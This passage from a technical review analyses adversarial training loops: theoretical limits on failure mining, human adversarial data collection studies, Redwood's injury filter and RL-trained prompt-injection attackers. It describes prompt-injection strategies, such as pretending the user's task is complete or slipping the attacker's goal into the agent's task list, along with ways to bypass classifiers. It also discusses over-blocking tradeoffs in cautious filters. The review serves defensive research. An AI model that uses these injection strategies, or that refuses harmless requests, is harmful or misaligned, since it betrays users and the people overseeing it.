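| Path design, floor in the worst case | *ε*²/8 | 0.031% | 0.00125% |
| Hierarchical design, ignoring constants | *ε*³ | 0.0125% | 0.0001% |
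| Hierarchical design, guaranteed | 543*ε*³ | 6.8% | 0.054% |
| Hierarchical design, floor in the worst case | *ε*³/2 | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

At *ε* = 5%, the proof for nine models guarantees only that the error is at most 6.8%, which is worse than the first model's error. It gives a better guarantee than the three-model proof only when *ε* is below about 2%. The true error may be far lower than either guarantee, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide whether the additional six models are worth training. The design is also slow, because separate teams working on the groups at the same time might all find the same weaknesses, so the groups have to be done in sequence.

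### Simulations on images and sentences

The proof shows only that bad cases exist, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the path design on two standard datasets to see how common such cases are. The first was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories. They trained a network with about 40,000 adjustable numbers and kept only the pictures it classified correctly, which ensured that a network of the same design could get every remaining picture right.

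They then ran the loop 100 times. In each round, they trained a new network from a random starting point, with extra weight on the pictures that earlier networks had got wrong. Every picture already had a correct label, so a program could stand in for the perfect annotators. They also ran the same loop 50 times on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

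The majority vote did not reach zero error on either dataset, although zero was attainable, and running more rounds did not get it there. Progress was more erratic on the sentences.

They also checked whether the bad runs resembled the case in the proof. For each pair of models, they took the inputs that both got wrong and measured the share that the vote also got wrong. In the proof's construction this share is 100%, because every pair overlaps on the same input. On CIFAR-10, the share after four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds. On SNLI, the share after six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error. The vote's error in those early rounds predicted almost nothing about its final error.

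Shared blind spots therefore seem to cause some of the stalling, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs. The paper's further claim that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad is harder to accept. Its evidence is that the spread between runs stays roughly constant, which could also happen if the runs kept changing rank. Early error was only weakly linked to final error, which suggests that many runs did change rank.

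The simulations also measured error on the networks' own training examples, so they show small networks failing to fit a fixed pool, which is a narrower problem than failing on new inputs. A larger network might have fitted the whole pool in one round.

### How far does the theorem reach?

Under the lower bound, every path design has some bad case, but one doesn't necessarily arise in a typical loop. The proof assumes that the learner makes the most damaging mistake its error limit allows in every round. Mistakes in real training aren't chosen to do damage, although networks with the same design and similar data do tend to share weaknesses. Shirali and colleagues construct a bad case even for very simple classifiers, which give one answer everywhere on a line except within two intervals.

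Although the shared blind spot can be there from the start, the full construction also takes many rounds to have its effect. At *ε* = 5%, the models start to copy old mistakes only after 40 rounds, twice as many as in the longest such experiment that the researchers knew of.

Assuming perfect annotators strengthens the negative result, because if a loop can stall even when the search finds every failure, better searching alone can't guarantee progress. But the assumption also weakens the positive results, because real annotators find only some failures. If they miss half of model A's errors, model B has no examples to learn the right answers from in those cases and can make the same mistakes. The improvement to order *ε*² in three rounds then no longer follows.

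Real attackers also differ from the theoretical annotators in that they don't have to report each failure in proportion to how common it is, which can help. An attacker that keeps retrying whatever defeated earlier models would find the shared input repeatedly and could raise its share of the training data well above 2.5%.

Developers can get a similar effect by replaying old failures, but replaying each past round in some fixed proportion doesn't remove the floor. The theorem covers every way of weighting whole error reports, though not weighting individual failures by how many successive models got them wrong. OpenAI's training for Atlas partly followed this second approach by prioritising attacks that still succeeded. The risk is that some failures persist because their labels are wrong, and the same paper proves that examples with random labels can come to dominate the data.

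A bigger network or longer training could also lower the floor by reducing *ε*, which the theory treats as constant across rounds. Cutting *ε* from 5% to 1% makes the path design's floor 25 times lower. The theory doesn't establish whether *ε* stays low as the training set fills with difficult examples, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Forgetting in loops that retrain language models

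The path design keeps all its data. If a loop instead trains each model only on its predecessor's failures, its training data depend entirely on the current model, which is a further problem. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of retraining on data that the current model has influenced. Such retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and if a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data.

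Failure mining fits the last condition badly, because a slight change in the weights can turn a failure into a success and remove it from the data. For a similar reason, the SVM loop that kept swapping two non-faces never settled. Even when retraining settles, the final model is only the best one for the data that it produces itself. A different model might do better on the data that it would produce.

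Results from language models are consistent with early stalling, but they don't show what causes it. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the loop accepted one update for Safin-1, two each for Qwen3.6-27B and Ministral-3-14B, and three for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each run then stopped because no further candidate passed the loop's checks.

The loop may have stopped after three rounds because its own safety test had become too easy, which is a simpler explanation than a three-round limit. The test used requests from the same pool as the training attacks, the WildJailbreak benchmark. On that benchmark's test set, attacks on the final models succeeded for only 0.35% to 2.6% of requests, so little room for improvement remained. X-Teaming, the attack kept out of training, still succeeded on 17% to 43% of the harmful behaviours tested. The limits on over-blocking and instruction following could also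 have ruled out safer candidates.

The final models showed little sign of having lost earlier safety training. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in the loop, ASR fell for three models and stayed at 0.25% for Safin-1. But Ministral's score fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 73.4% to 70.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test. These are single runs, so part of the drop may be chance. The checks that decided which updates to accept didn't include either test, so they could not have caught such a loss.

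Developers can avoid some forgetting by storing new lessons outside the model's weights. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-round loop on a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful requests. After each round of jailbreaks, an automated defender added rules to the filter and left the underlying model unchanged. By the last round, the guardrail stopped 45% of the newest attacks, up from none at the start, and the attacker needed an average of 11.1 turns to succeed, up from 1.5.

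Huang and colleagues then tested every version of the guardrail against the attacks from every round. Later versions blocked more of both the old and new attacks. This lack of forgetting is unsurprising because new rules didn't overwrite the old ones, and it doesn't show that retraining a network would turn out the same way. But the same test works for any loop. A developer who saves each round's attacks and replays them against every new model will notice if attacks from the first round start to succeed again.

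## Do rounds of human attacks reduce errors on ordinary inputs?

In theory, a mining loop can stall even when annotators find every failure, but only experiments can show what happens in practice. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups paid people to attack a language model, retrained it on the failures they found, and tested it on inputs not written to fool it.

Two of these groups built on Dynabench, a web platform where people write examples for a live model and immediately see its predictions. Other people check the labels, and developers can use the verified examples to train the next model. One of its first four tasks was hate-speech detection, on which trained analysts attacked a model over four rounds, with retraining after each. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, argue that the worst case is much more interesting than the average one for critical systems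 that deal with people. That is a good reason to collect attacks, but it doesn't show whether training on them helps in the average case.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the task from the SNLI simulations, natural language inference (NLI), but with a passage in place of the first sentence. The researchers asked crowdworkers to write statements that a model would misjudge. When a worker succeeded, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the new examples and large existing datasets.

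In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' statements caused verified model errors. The rate fell to 8.1% in the second round. In the third, which added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts, it was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. The drop can't all be attributed to mining, because the researchers also switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained language model, after the first round.

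Accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI whether or not it was trained on the adversarial data, and its scores on MNLI, a more varied collection of ordinary examples, changed by at most 0.2 points. On the adversarial tests, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 53.7%. When Nie and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary training examples with the same number of adversarial ones, scores on the ordinary tests changed by half a point or less, and not always upwards.

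These comparisons aren't very sensitive, since a model with 943,000 ordinary training examples has little left to gain on ordinary tests. RoBERTa trained on the 163,000 adversarial examples alone scored only 83.5% on SNLI, but it had far less data.

### One round, with workers assigned at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They had 741 workers read the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and write questions that a phrase from the passage could answer. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. The first group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15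 for each question that fooled the model.

The researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT group and the ordinary group. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same attackers had written, including those that had not fooled BERT. The third was a random sample of the ordinary questions. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets.

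The table shows RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers after training on each set. The adversarial test uses questions that people in an earlier project wrote to fool a RoBERTa model. The other columns show results on existing question-answering datasets.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | NewsQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 33.8% | 60.0% | 37.0% | 34.1% |
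| Random sample from the same attackers | 21.3% | 39.5% | 65.4% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8% | 44.0% | 66.4% | 47.0% | 24.4% |

Models trained on adversarial data scored higher than those trained on ordinary data on the adversarial test and on DROP, which was also collected adversarially, but lower on the other three. The pattern was stronger for BERT itself. Training it on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones gave significantly higher scores on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and the gap was more than ten points on six of them.

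The first two rows are the more troubling comparison for failure mining. The same people wrote both sets under the same incentive, and the only difference is that the researchers kept just the successful attacks in one of them. Keeping only the successes raised the score on the adversarial test by 0.6 points and lowered scores on NewsQA, SQuAD and TriviaQA by between five and seven points.

The workers' choice of questions suggests a reason. Of 1,130 ordinary held-out questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about something else. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT gets less practice at common, easy ones. In the notation of the office-assistant example, the training data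 follow the attackers' shares *aᵢ*, but the developer cares about the frequencies in use, *pᵢ*.

Adding each set to 23,100 questions from an existing dataset helped somewhat, as the adversarial sets then matched ordinary data on more of the outside tests. But RoBERTa still scored ten points lower on NewsQA when the added questions were only those that had fooled BERT.

Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, so that their attacks stay closer to ordinary questions. Kiela and colleagues report that in Dynabench's sentiment-analysis project, workers who edited real reviews produced more linguistically diverse attacks than workers who wrote sentences from scratch.

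### Twenty rounds on ten passages

One round of attacks against an unchanging model hardly tests repeated retraining. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that adversarial data would help on ordinary tests after enough rounds. They ran 20 rounds, which they made feasible by using only ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote statements about these paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph.

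The experiment had three arms, each with its own workers and 550 new statements per round:

- *No model.* Workers wrote statements without seeing any predictions.
- *Fixed model.* Workers earned a bonus for fooling a RoBERTa model that stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
- *Updated model.* Workers earned the same bonus, but the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything this arm had collected.

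Other workers relabelled every statement, and the researchers discarded those with too little agreement. This left 7,684 statements in the first arm, 7,102 in the second and 6,911 in the third. To compare the data, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same starting model on each arm's accumulated statements after each round.

For the test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs, with no model involved. The researchers removed 21 that too many crowdworkers got wrong. Individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time on the rest.

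Training on ordinary data gave the best model over the first four rounds, but the ordinary arm then levelled off while the adversarial arms kept improving. After 20 rounds, the updated-model arm made 26% fewer errors than the ordinary arm, and the fixed-model arm fell in between. All three differences were statistically significant. The best model from the updated arm reached 84.4%, which would put the ordinary arm at about 79%. That model was still almost nine points below human performance, but the researchers stopped at that point because scores on their validation data were starting to level off.

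The middle arm separates two causes. Its lead over the ordinary arm comes from asking people to fool a model, and the updated arm's further lead comes from retraining that model between rounds.

Retraining also changed what people wrote. Statements in the updated arm grew more complex over the rounds, while those in the other arms stayed much the same. Updated-arm statements averaged 12.1 words against 10.1 in the ordinary arm, used a wider vocabulary and resembled one another less. Their labels were also harder to guess without the paragraph. A model that saw only the statement guessed correctly 69.7% of the time in the updated arm and 75.4% in the ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues think that such varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from in small numbers but cover more of the task in large ones. This fits the crossover after the early rounds, though they didn't test the explanation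 separately.

The expert test is closer to ordinary input than anything an attacker writes, but it isn't a sample of real use. The researchers meant it to be challenging and wrote 680 of its 1,000 statements themselves. The ordinary arm might have compared better with the other two on a plainer test. The ranking was the same on a second test that pooled held-out statements from all three arms, but two of those arms were adversarial.

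The advantage also shrank with a newer model, ALBERT. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data from the updated arm, which is 16% fewer errors. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

### How the two findings fit together

Kaushik and colleagues found that adversarial data hurt performance on outside tests, while Wallace and colleagues found that it helped on a test without attacks. Wallace and colleagues ran more rounds, but a larger training set doesn't explain their result. Their updated arm had fewer than 7,000 statements after 20 rounds, compared with about 11,300 questions in Kaushik and colleagues' single-round training set. Retraining can't fully explain the result either, because the fixed-model arm also beat ordinary data.

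The difference in how the models were tested probably matters more. The 20-round experiment collected nearly 700 verified statements about each of ten paragraphs and tested the models on those same paragraphs. The question-answering experiment had about three questions for each of 3,412 passages and tested the models on other datasets. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on shared words, the advantage disappeared and all three arms scored about the same as the starting model.

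The results of the two experiments are therefore fairly consistent. Many rounds reduced errors on new statements about familiar passages, but neither experiment showed a general benefit on unfamiliar data. Wallace and colleagues argue that a loop with many more passages could bring the same gains to the whole task, but they couldn't test this because they used only ten passages.

Adversarial data did harm in the question-answering experiment but not in the 20-round one, plausibly because the starting models differed. Wallace and colleagues began their 20 rounds with a RoBERTa model that had already learned from SNLI, MNLI and a third dataset, whereas the worst results in the question-answering experiment came from models trained on adversarial questions alone. Likewise, in Adversarial NLI, scores on ordinary tests stayed steady when the researchers kept the old data and were much lower when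 they left it out.

Frequent updates may still be worthwhile because they stop attackers from repeating themselves. Workers facing a fixed model have no reason to move on from an attack that works. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that annotators will explore widely at first and then settle on whatever kind of reasoning the current model finds hardest. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, 38% of the verified errors that Nie and colleagues examined involved numbers or quantities, including dates and ages. The share was 32% in the second round and much lower in the third, by which time the models had trained on many such examples.

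### Redwood's injury filter

For some systems, a lower average error rate isn't enough because a single failure could be catastrophic. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied a harmless stand-in for this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The classifier failed if it let such a sentence through.

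The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets and then attacked it in three ways:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand until the classifier gave one an injury score below 5%.
2. GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

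After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data so far. To keep the training set the same size for the comparison, they removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added.

New failures became harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 to fool the last. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44-minute figure is uncertain (95% interval 31 to 67). Most of the attacks that beat the last classifier would also have beaten the earlier ones, so retraining left old weaknesses in place and doesn't seem to have created many new ones.

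There was no such improvement on ordinary data. The researchers collected another 100,033 snippets without trying to fool a classifier, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The four successive classifiers missed two, three, two and two of these. The first classifier left later ones almost no room to improve, and the counts are far too small to reveal a modest change in either direction.

It did so well partly because the filter was very cautious. In these tests, the filter blocked any snippet with an injury score above about 0.2%, which meant blocking about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This was tolerable for a story generator, which could try another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. Refusing a quarter of harmless requests would be a serious problem for a chatbot.

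Attack time is also a limited measure because it shows only how much effort a contractor needs to find a failure. It can't be converted into a failure rate in deployment, and an attacker with an hour to spare could usually still expect to succeed.

The Redwood team later described the project much less favourably and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. It had hoped to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but fell well short. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random snippets or eliminated flagrant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the sentence through.

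The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases and gave the classifier few blatant ones to learn from. It had updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted stage, which let contractors reuse simple tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified over 99% of the held-out tool-assisted snippets as harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. In the stalling theory's terms, its error *ε* on the mined examples was very large.

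The team also suspected that much of the increase in attack time came from the classifier learning to spot the contractors' habits. Because so much had gone wrong in the execution, the team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. It planned further work on simpler tasks that a program could check.

### People in the loops of 2025 and 2026

In recent retraining loops, programs do more of the searching for failures, and people often correct the failures or test the result. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a vision model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Their pipeline looks for pictures and phrases on which the current version fails. Other AI models check the proposed outlines, and people correct the ones that need it. The researchers retrained SAM 3 six times in one phase and seven times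 in the next.

The mined data included hard negatives, which here are phrases for things that aren't in the picture. Carion and colleagues report that adding them improved the results. But their benchmark also contains hard negatives, so the improvement could be larger there than on the phrases users normally type.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a version of GPT-5-Mini against an automated attacker, then had people test it. The training tasks set up a conflict between instructions. For example, a trusted message might tell the model to keep a PIN secret, and the attacker would then write a less trusted message to try to make it disobey. A short program graded each answer.

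The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model on the same kinds of task, and let them refine their attacks as they went. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and on 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (52 on average, up from 33). Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The result shows resistance to human attackers, who were new to the model, but only on types of task it had already seen.

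The model's scores on ordinary science and mathematics tests held steady, but it did worse on questions typical of ChatGPT conversations. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training had included some ordinary tasks to prevent this kind of loss.

Guo and colleagues limited over-blocking by including training tasks with harmless requests that the attacker had reworded to look forbidden. The model failed these tasks if it refused. Leaving them out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the model's helpfulness score on safety-sensitive conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a developer who looked only at the attack results would have preferred the less helpful model.

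People may also remain useful as attackers. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites concerns that automated attacks are limited in creativity and coverage. It points to Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge based on Dynabench that recruited people from diverse communities to find failures in image generators.

*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) automates much of the Adversarial NLI procedure and changes how it selects failures. Its system groups a model's verified failures by type, then chooses which types to sample for retraining with a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which options earn the highest reward. The reward is calculated after retraining from the improvement on validation data, with deductions for forgetting and for the amount of data used. A type of failure that is frequent but yields little improvement when used for retraining should therefore earn a low reward, which addresses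 the problem that Kaushik and colleagues found with keeping every successful attack. Whether this reduces errors on ordinary inputs depends on whether the validation data resemble those inputs.

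## How much of the failure space does the search reach?

A loop that picks which types of failure to train on can only pick from the types its search has found. The number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how many types the search has found. An attacker that finds one trick for fooling a browser agent can reword it for a thousand different tasks and record a success on each, which gives the developer a large training set about a single weakness.

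### More successful attacks, weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker supplies better training data. It compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, two attackers trained with reinforcement learning to write indirect prompt injections. Both attacked agents on 560 simulated tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also collected more successful injections, 7,132 compared with 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rates were closer, at 27.32% of tasks for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

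The researchers then trained each model on each attacker's successes, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. One was a static attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two were adaptive searches in which a language model rewrites an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table shows the worst-case ASR, the share of the 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

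| Defender and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 tasks) | 47.5% (19 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 tasks) | 27.5% (11 tasks) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 20.0% (8 tasks) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% (6 tasks) | 12.5% (5 tasks) |

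PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks wide and could easily be due to chance.

Some of the resistance of the model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks may come from being less able or less willing to act at all, which is another possible explanation for the large gap. The original Qwen3-4B completed 60 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on PISmith's attacks completed 59 and the version trained on RL-Hammer's completed only 53. Fine-tuning did much more damage to Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 39 completed tasks to 15 or 16, so its low ASR is weak evidence of how well it recognises attacks.

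The comparison shows that a higher attack success rate in the search doesn't guarantee a stronger defender. He et al. suspected that PISmith had used the same few strategies on more tasks.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Both attackers learn through group relative policy optimization. The attacker writes several injections for one task, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes injections with a positive result more likely. If two of six injections work, each success gets +1.41 and each failure −0.71. A success gets the same +1.41 whether its strategy is new or one the attacker has used many times, so the attacker gets no extra reward for finding new strategies.

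Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for where in the loop this narrowing begins. Successful attacks were less varied than the full set the attacker had written, so rewarding only successes pulls the attacker towards a narrower range. Attacks that most resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled earlier failures, so the attacker also gains by imitating what has worked. Retraining the defender delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it, and smaller training updates made little difference.

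Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, report a milder version of the same problem. Reinforcement learning raised their attacker's average success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the types of harm it had trained on, but its successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so greater success doesn't always come with less variety. The experiment's design may have helped keep the attacks varied, since every prompt gave the attacker a specific goal and a way to disguise it, and so supplied much of the variety.

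One remedy is to reward variety directly, as Padmakumar and colleagues did by adding a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, the attacker became more varied and did better on unfamiliar types of harm. In another, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They ran each configuration once, so it isn't clear how often either outcome would recur.

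Such a reward can also measure the wrong kind of variety. RL-Hammer tested rewards for injections that differed in wording or in embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The attacker earned the reward by changing capital letters, rephrasing sentences and adding irrelevant text at the start, while keeping the same strategy. PISmith instead gets a bonus for less predictable word choices, but the bonus shrinks once enough attacks succeed, since by then the attacker has found something worth repeating.

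### A dictionary of strategies

To count strategies, a developer needs a description of each attack that ignores its wording and its particular target. He and colleagues adapted a method that Dabas and colleagues had developed for jailbreaks. It builds a strategy dictionary in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the specific task, how the text redirects the agent. One injection may get several explanations if it combines several strategies.
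2. A second model turns each explanation into an embedding.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of basic vectors, here 32, such that every explanation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them.
4. A language model names each basic vector after the explanations that contribute most to it, and the researchers merge near-duplicates.

The third step, sparse dictionary learning, minimises ½‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α*‖*Γ*‖₁, where *X* holds the explanations, *D* the basic vectors and *Γ* the weights. The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. One entry in the resulting dictionary covers injections where the attacker pretends the user's task is already finished, and another covers injections where the attacker presents their goal as part of the agent's own task list.

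The explainability score tests whether an attack is new by measuring how fully the known strategies in the dictionary account for it. The algorithm picks the five most relevant entries. A language model then breaks the attack into components and checks which ones those entries cover, counting critical components double. It rates the coverage from 1 to 5, with 5 requiring at least 95%, and the rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reworded old attack should score near 1 and a new strategy near 0.

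He and colleagues used this score to look for mode collapse. Every 25 training steps, they rebuilt each attacker's dictionary from everything it had found so far and tested how well the dictionary explained the chat-formatting attacks they had kept out of training. The score should rise if the search keeps finding relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's stopped rising or slowly fell after the first two rebuilds.

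The score can fall even though a growing collection can't lose a strategy. The dictionary has a fixed size, and the researchers suggest that thousands of repeats may have crowded out the rarer strategies. The score therefore depends on how often each strategy appears in the collection, as well as which strategies it contains. It also depends on a language model's judgement, which nobody has checked against human labels.

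### Rewarding the attacker for something new

When an attack succeeds, PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward of 1 minus the attack's explainability score. An attack that scores 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and one that scores 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. Failed attacks earn no extra reward, so the attacker can't collect it by producing nonsense.

The dictionary has to change during the search, or the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that strategy forever. It also has to keep old attacks, or the attacker could return to strategies it had dropped. He and colleagues therefore rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old records and adding new ones that score below 0.5.

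With this reward, the attacker's dictionary scored about 0.60 on the held-out attacks for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on its attacks also produced the strongest defender in all four settings. The worst-case attack success rate was 20% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5% after supervised fine-tuning. Lost ability is less likely to explain the result this time, because the Qwen3-4B defender trained with reinforcement learning completed 58 of 97 ordinary tasks, five more than the one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

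Variety isn't the only possible cause. PIPETTE's attacker also succeeded on the most tasks, collected the most injections (8,299 against Qwen3-4B), and practised on 12 tasks per step while the others practised on four. The number of injections can't explain the whole pattern, though, because on Qwen3-4B the defender was much weaker with 7,132 injections than with 4,282, but strongest with 8,299.

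The full system also changes the defender's training. The agent learns to check whether the material it has just read contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also rewards individual words based on whether the agent would be more likely to write them if told to ignore the injection or to obey it. Under the more successful of the two adaptive searches, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Both models completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

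These results are strong, but the test was narrow. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because static attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate performance on the whole benchmark. The adaptive searches used a small attacker model and no instructions aimed at PIPETTE's defences. The system also went through only one round, so its attacker never faced the retrained defender and couldn't have found any weakness that the retraining introduced.

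### Does variety matter more than number?

Separating the effect of coverage from that of training set size requires varying one and keeping the other fixed. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an attacker guided by a list of injection techniques, cites a result of this kind for jailbreaks. With the size of the training set unchanged, defenders resisted unseen attacks better when the set covered more of the skills that make up a jailbreak.

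Training on more attacks can even make a defender more vulnerable. *AutoPI* also cites a prompt-injection experiment in which researchers added attacks written by a reinforcement-learning attacker to a defender's training set. The new attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

However, there is some evidence that training against one attack strategy also helps against others. SecAlign, an earlier defence, trained on only two simple types of injection, and its developers reported that it resisted stronger attacks that were not in its training data. It is uncertain how far this protection extends, because adaptive attackers later broke SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign.

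A varied training set can also contain too few examples of a strategy for the model to learn it, as the stalling theory predicts. Developers therefore need many strategies and enough examples of each.

Quality-diversity search addresses both needs by setting aside space for each kind of attack. The best-known version for language models is Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024), which *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes as an archive that spreads attacks across predefined styles and topics. We can picture the archive as a grid with a row for each style and a column for each topic. In this kind of search, a new attack competes only with the attack already in its cell, so a strong attack in one cell can't displace a weaker one in another, and the search can keep improving both. But a full grid shows only that the search has covered the styles and topics someone listed in advance.

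*Stable-GFlowNet* also suggests a better way to report such a search. It groups successful attacks by similarity and reports the number of groups alongside the ASR, then trains a defender on one method's attacks and tests it against another's. The number of groups depends on the similarity threshold, so two studies' counts are comparable only if they use the same one.

### Estimating what the search has not seen

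Once we have a list of strategies, a harder question is how many more there are. Ecologists face the same problem when they have caught some of the species in a forest and want to know about the rest. A standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, reporting on codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

Suppose an attacker has made 200 successful attacks using 40 strategies, 12 of which appear only once. Dividing the number of strategies seen once by the number of successes gives an estimate of 12/200 = 6%, so about 6% of this attacker's next successes should use a strategy outside those 40.

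If we remove one of the 200 attacks at random, its strategy will be missing from the other 199 only if that attack was the sole example of it, which is true of 12 of the 200. The removed attack stands in for the next one, so the chance that the next attack uses a new strategy is about 12 in 200.

The same answer follows from algebra. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that a success by this attacker uses strategy *i*. After *n* independent successes, the expected probability that the next one uses a new strategy is the sum of *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*)ⁿ over all strategies. The expected Good–Turing estimate is the sum of *sᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. These two expected values differ by at most 1/*n*, which is half a percentage point here.

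A single sample can still mislead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any distribution of strategies. At 200 samples and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth, and narrowing this to one point would take about 257,000 samples. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/*n*, so the typical error at 200 samples is at most about seven points, a bound still larger than the 6% estimate itself.

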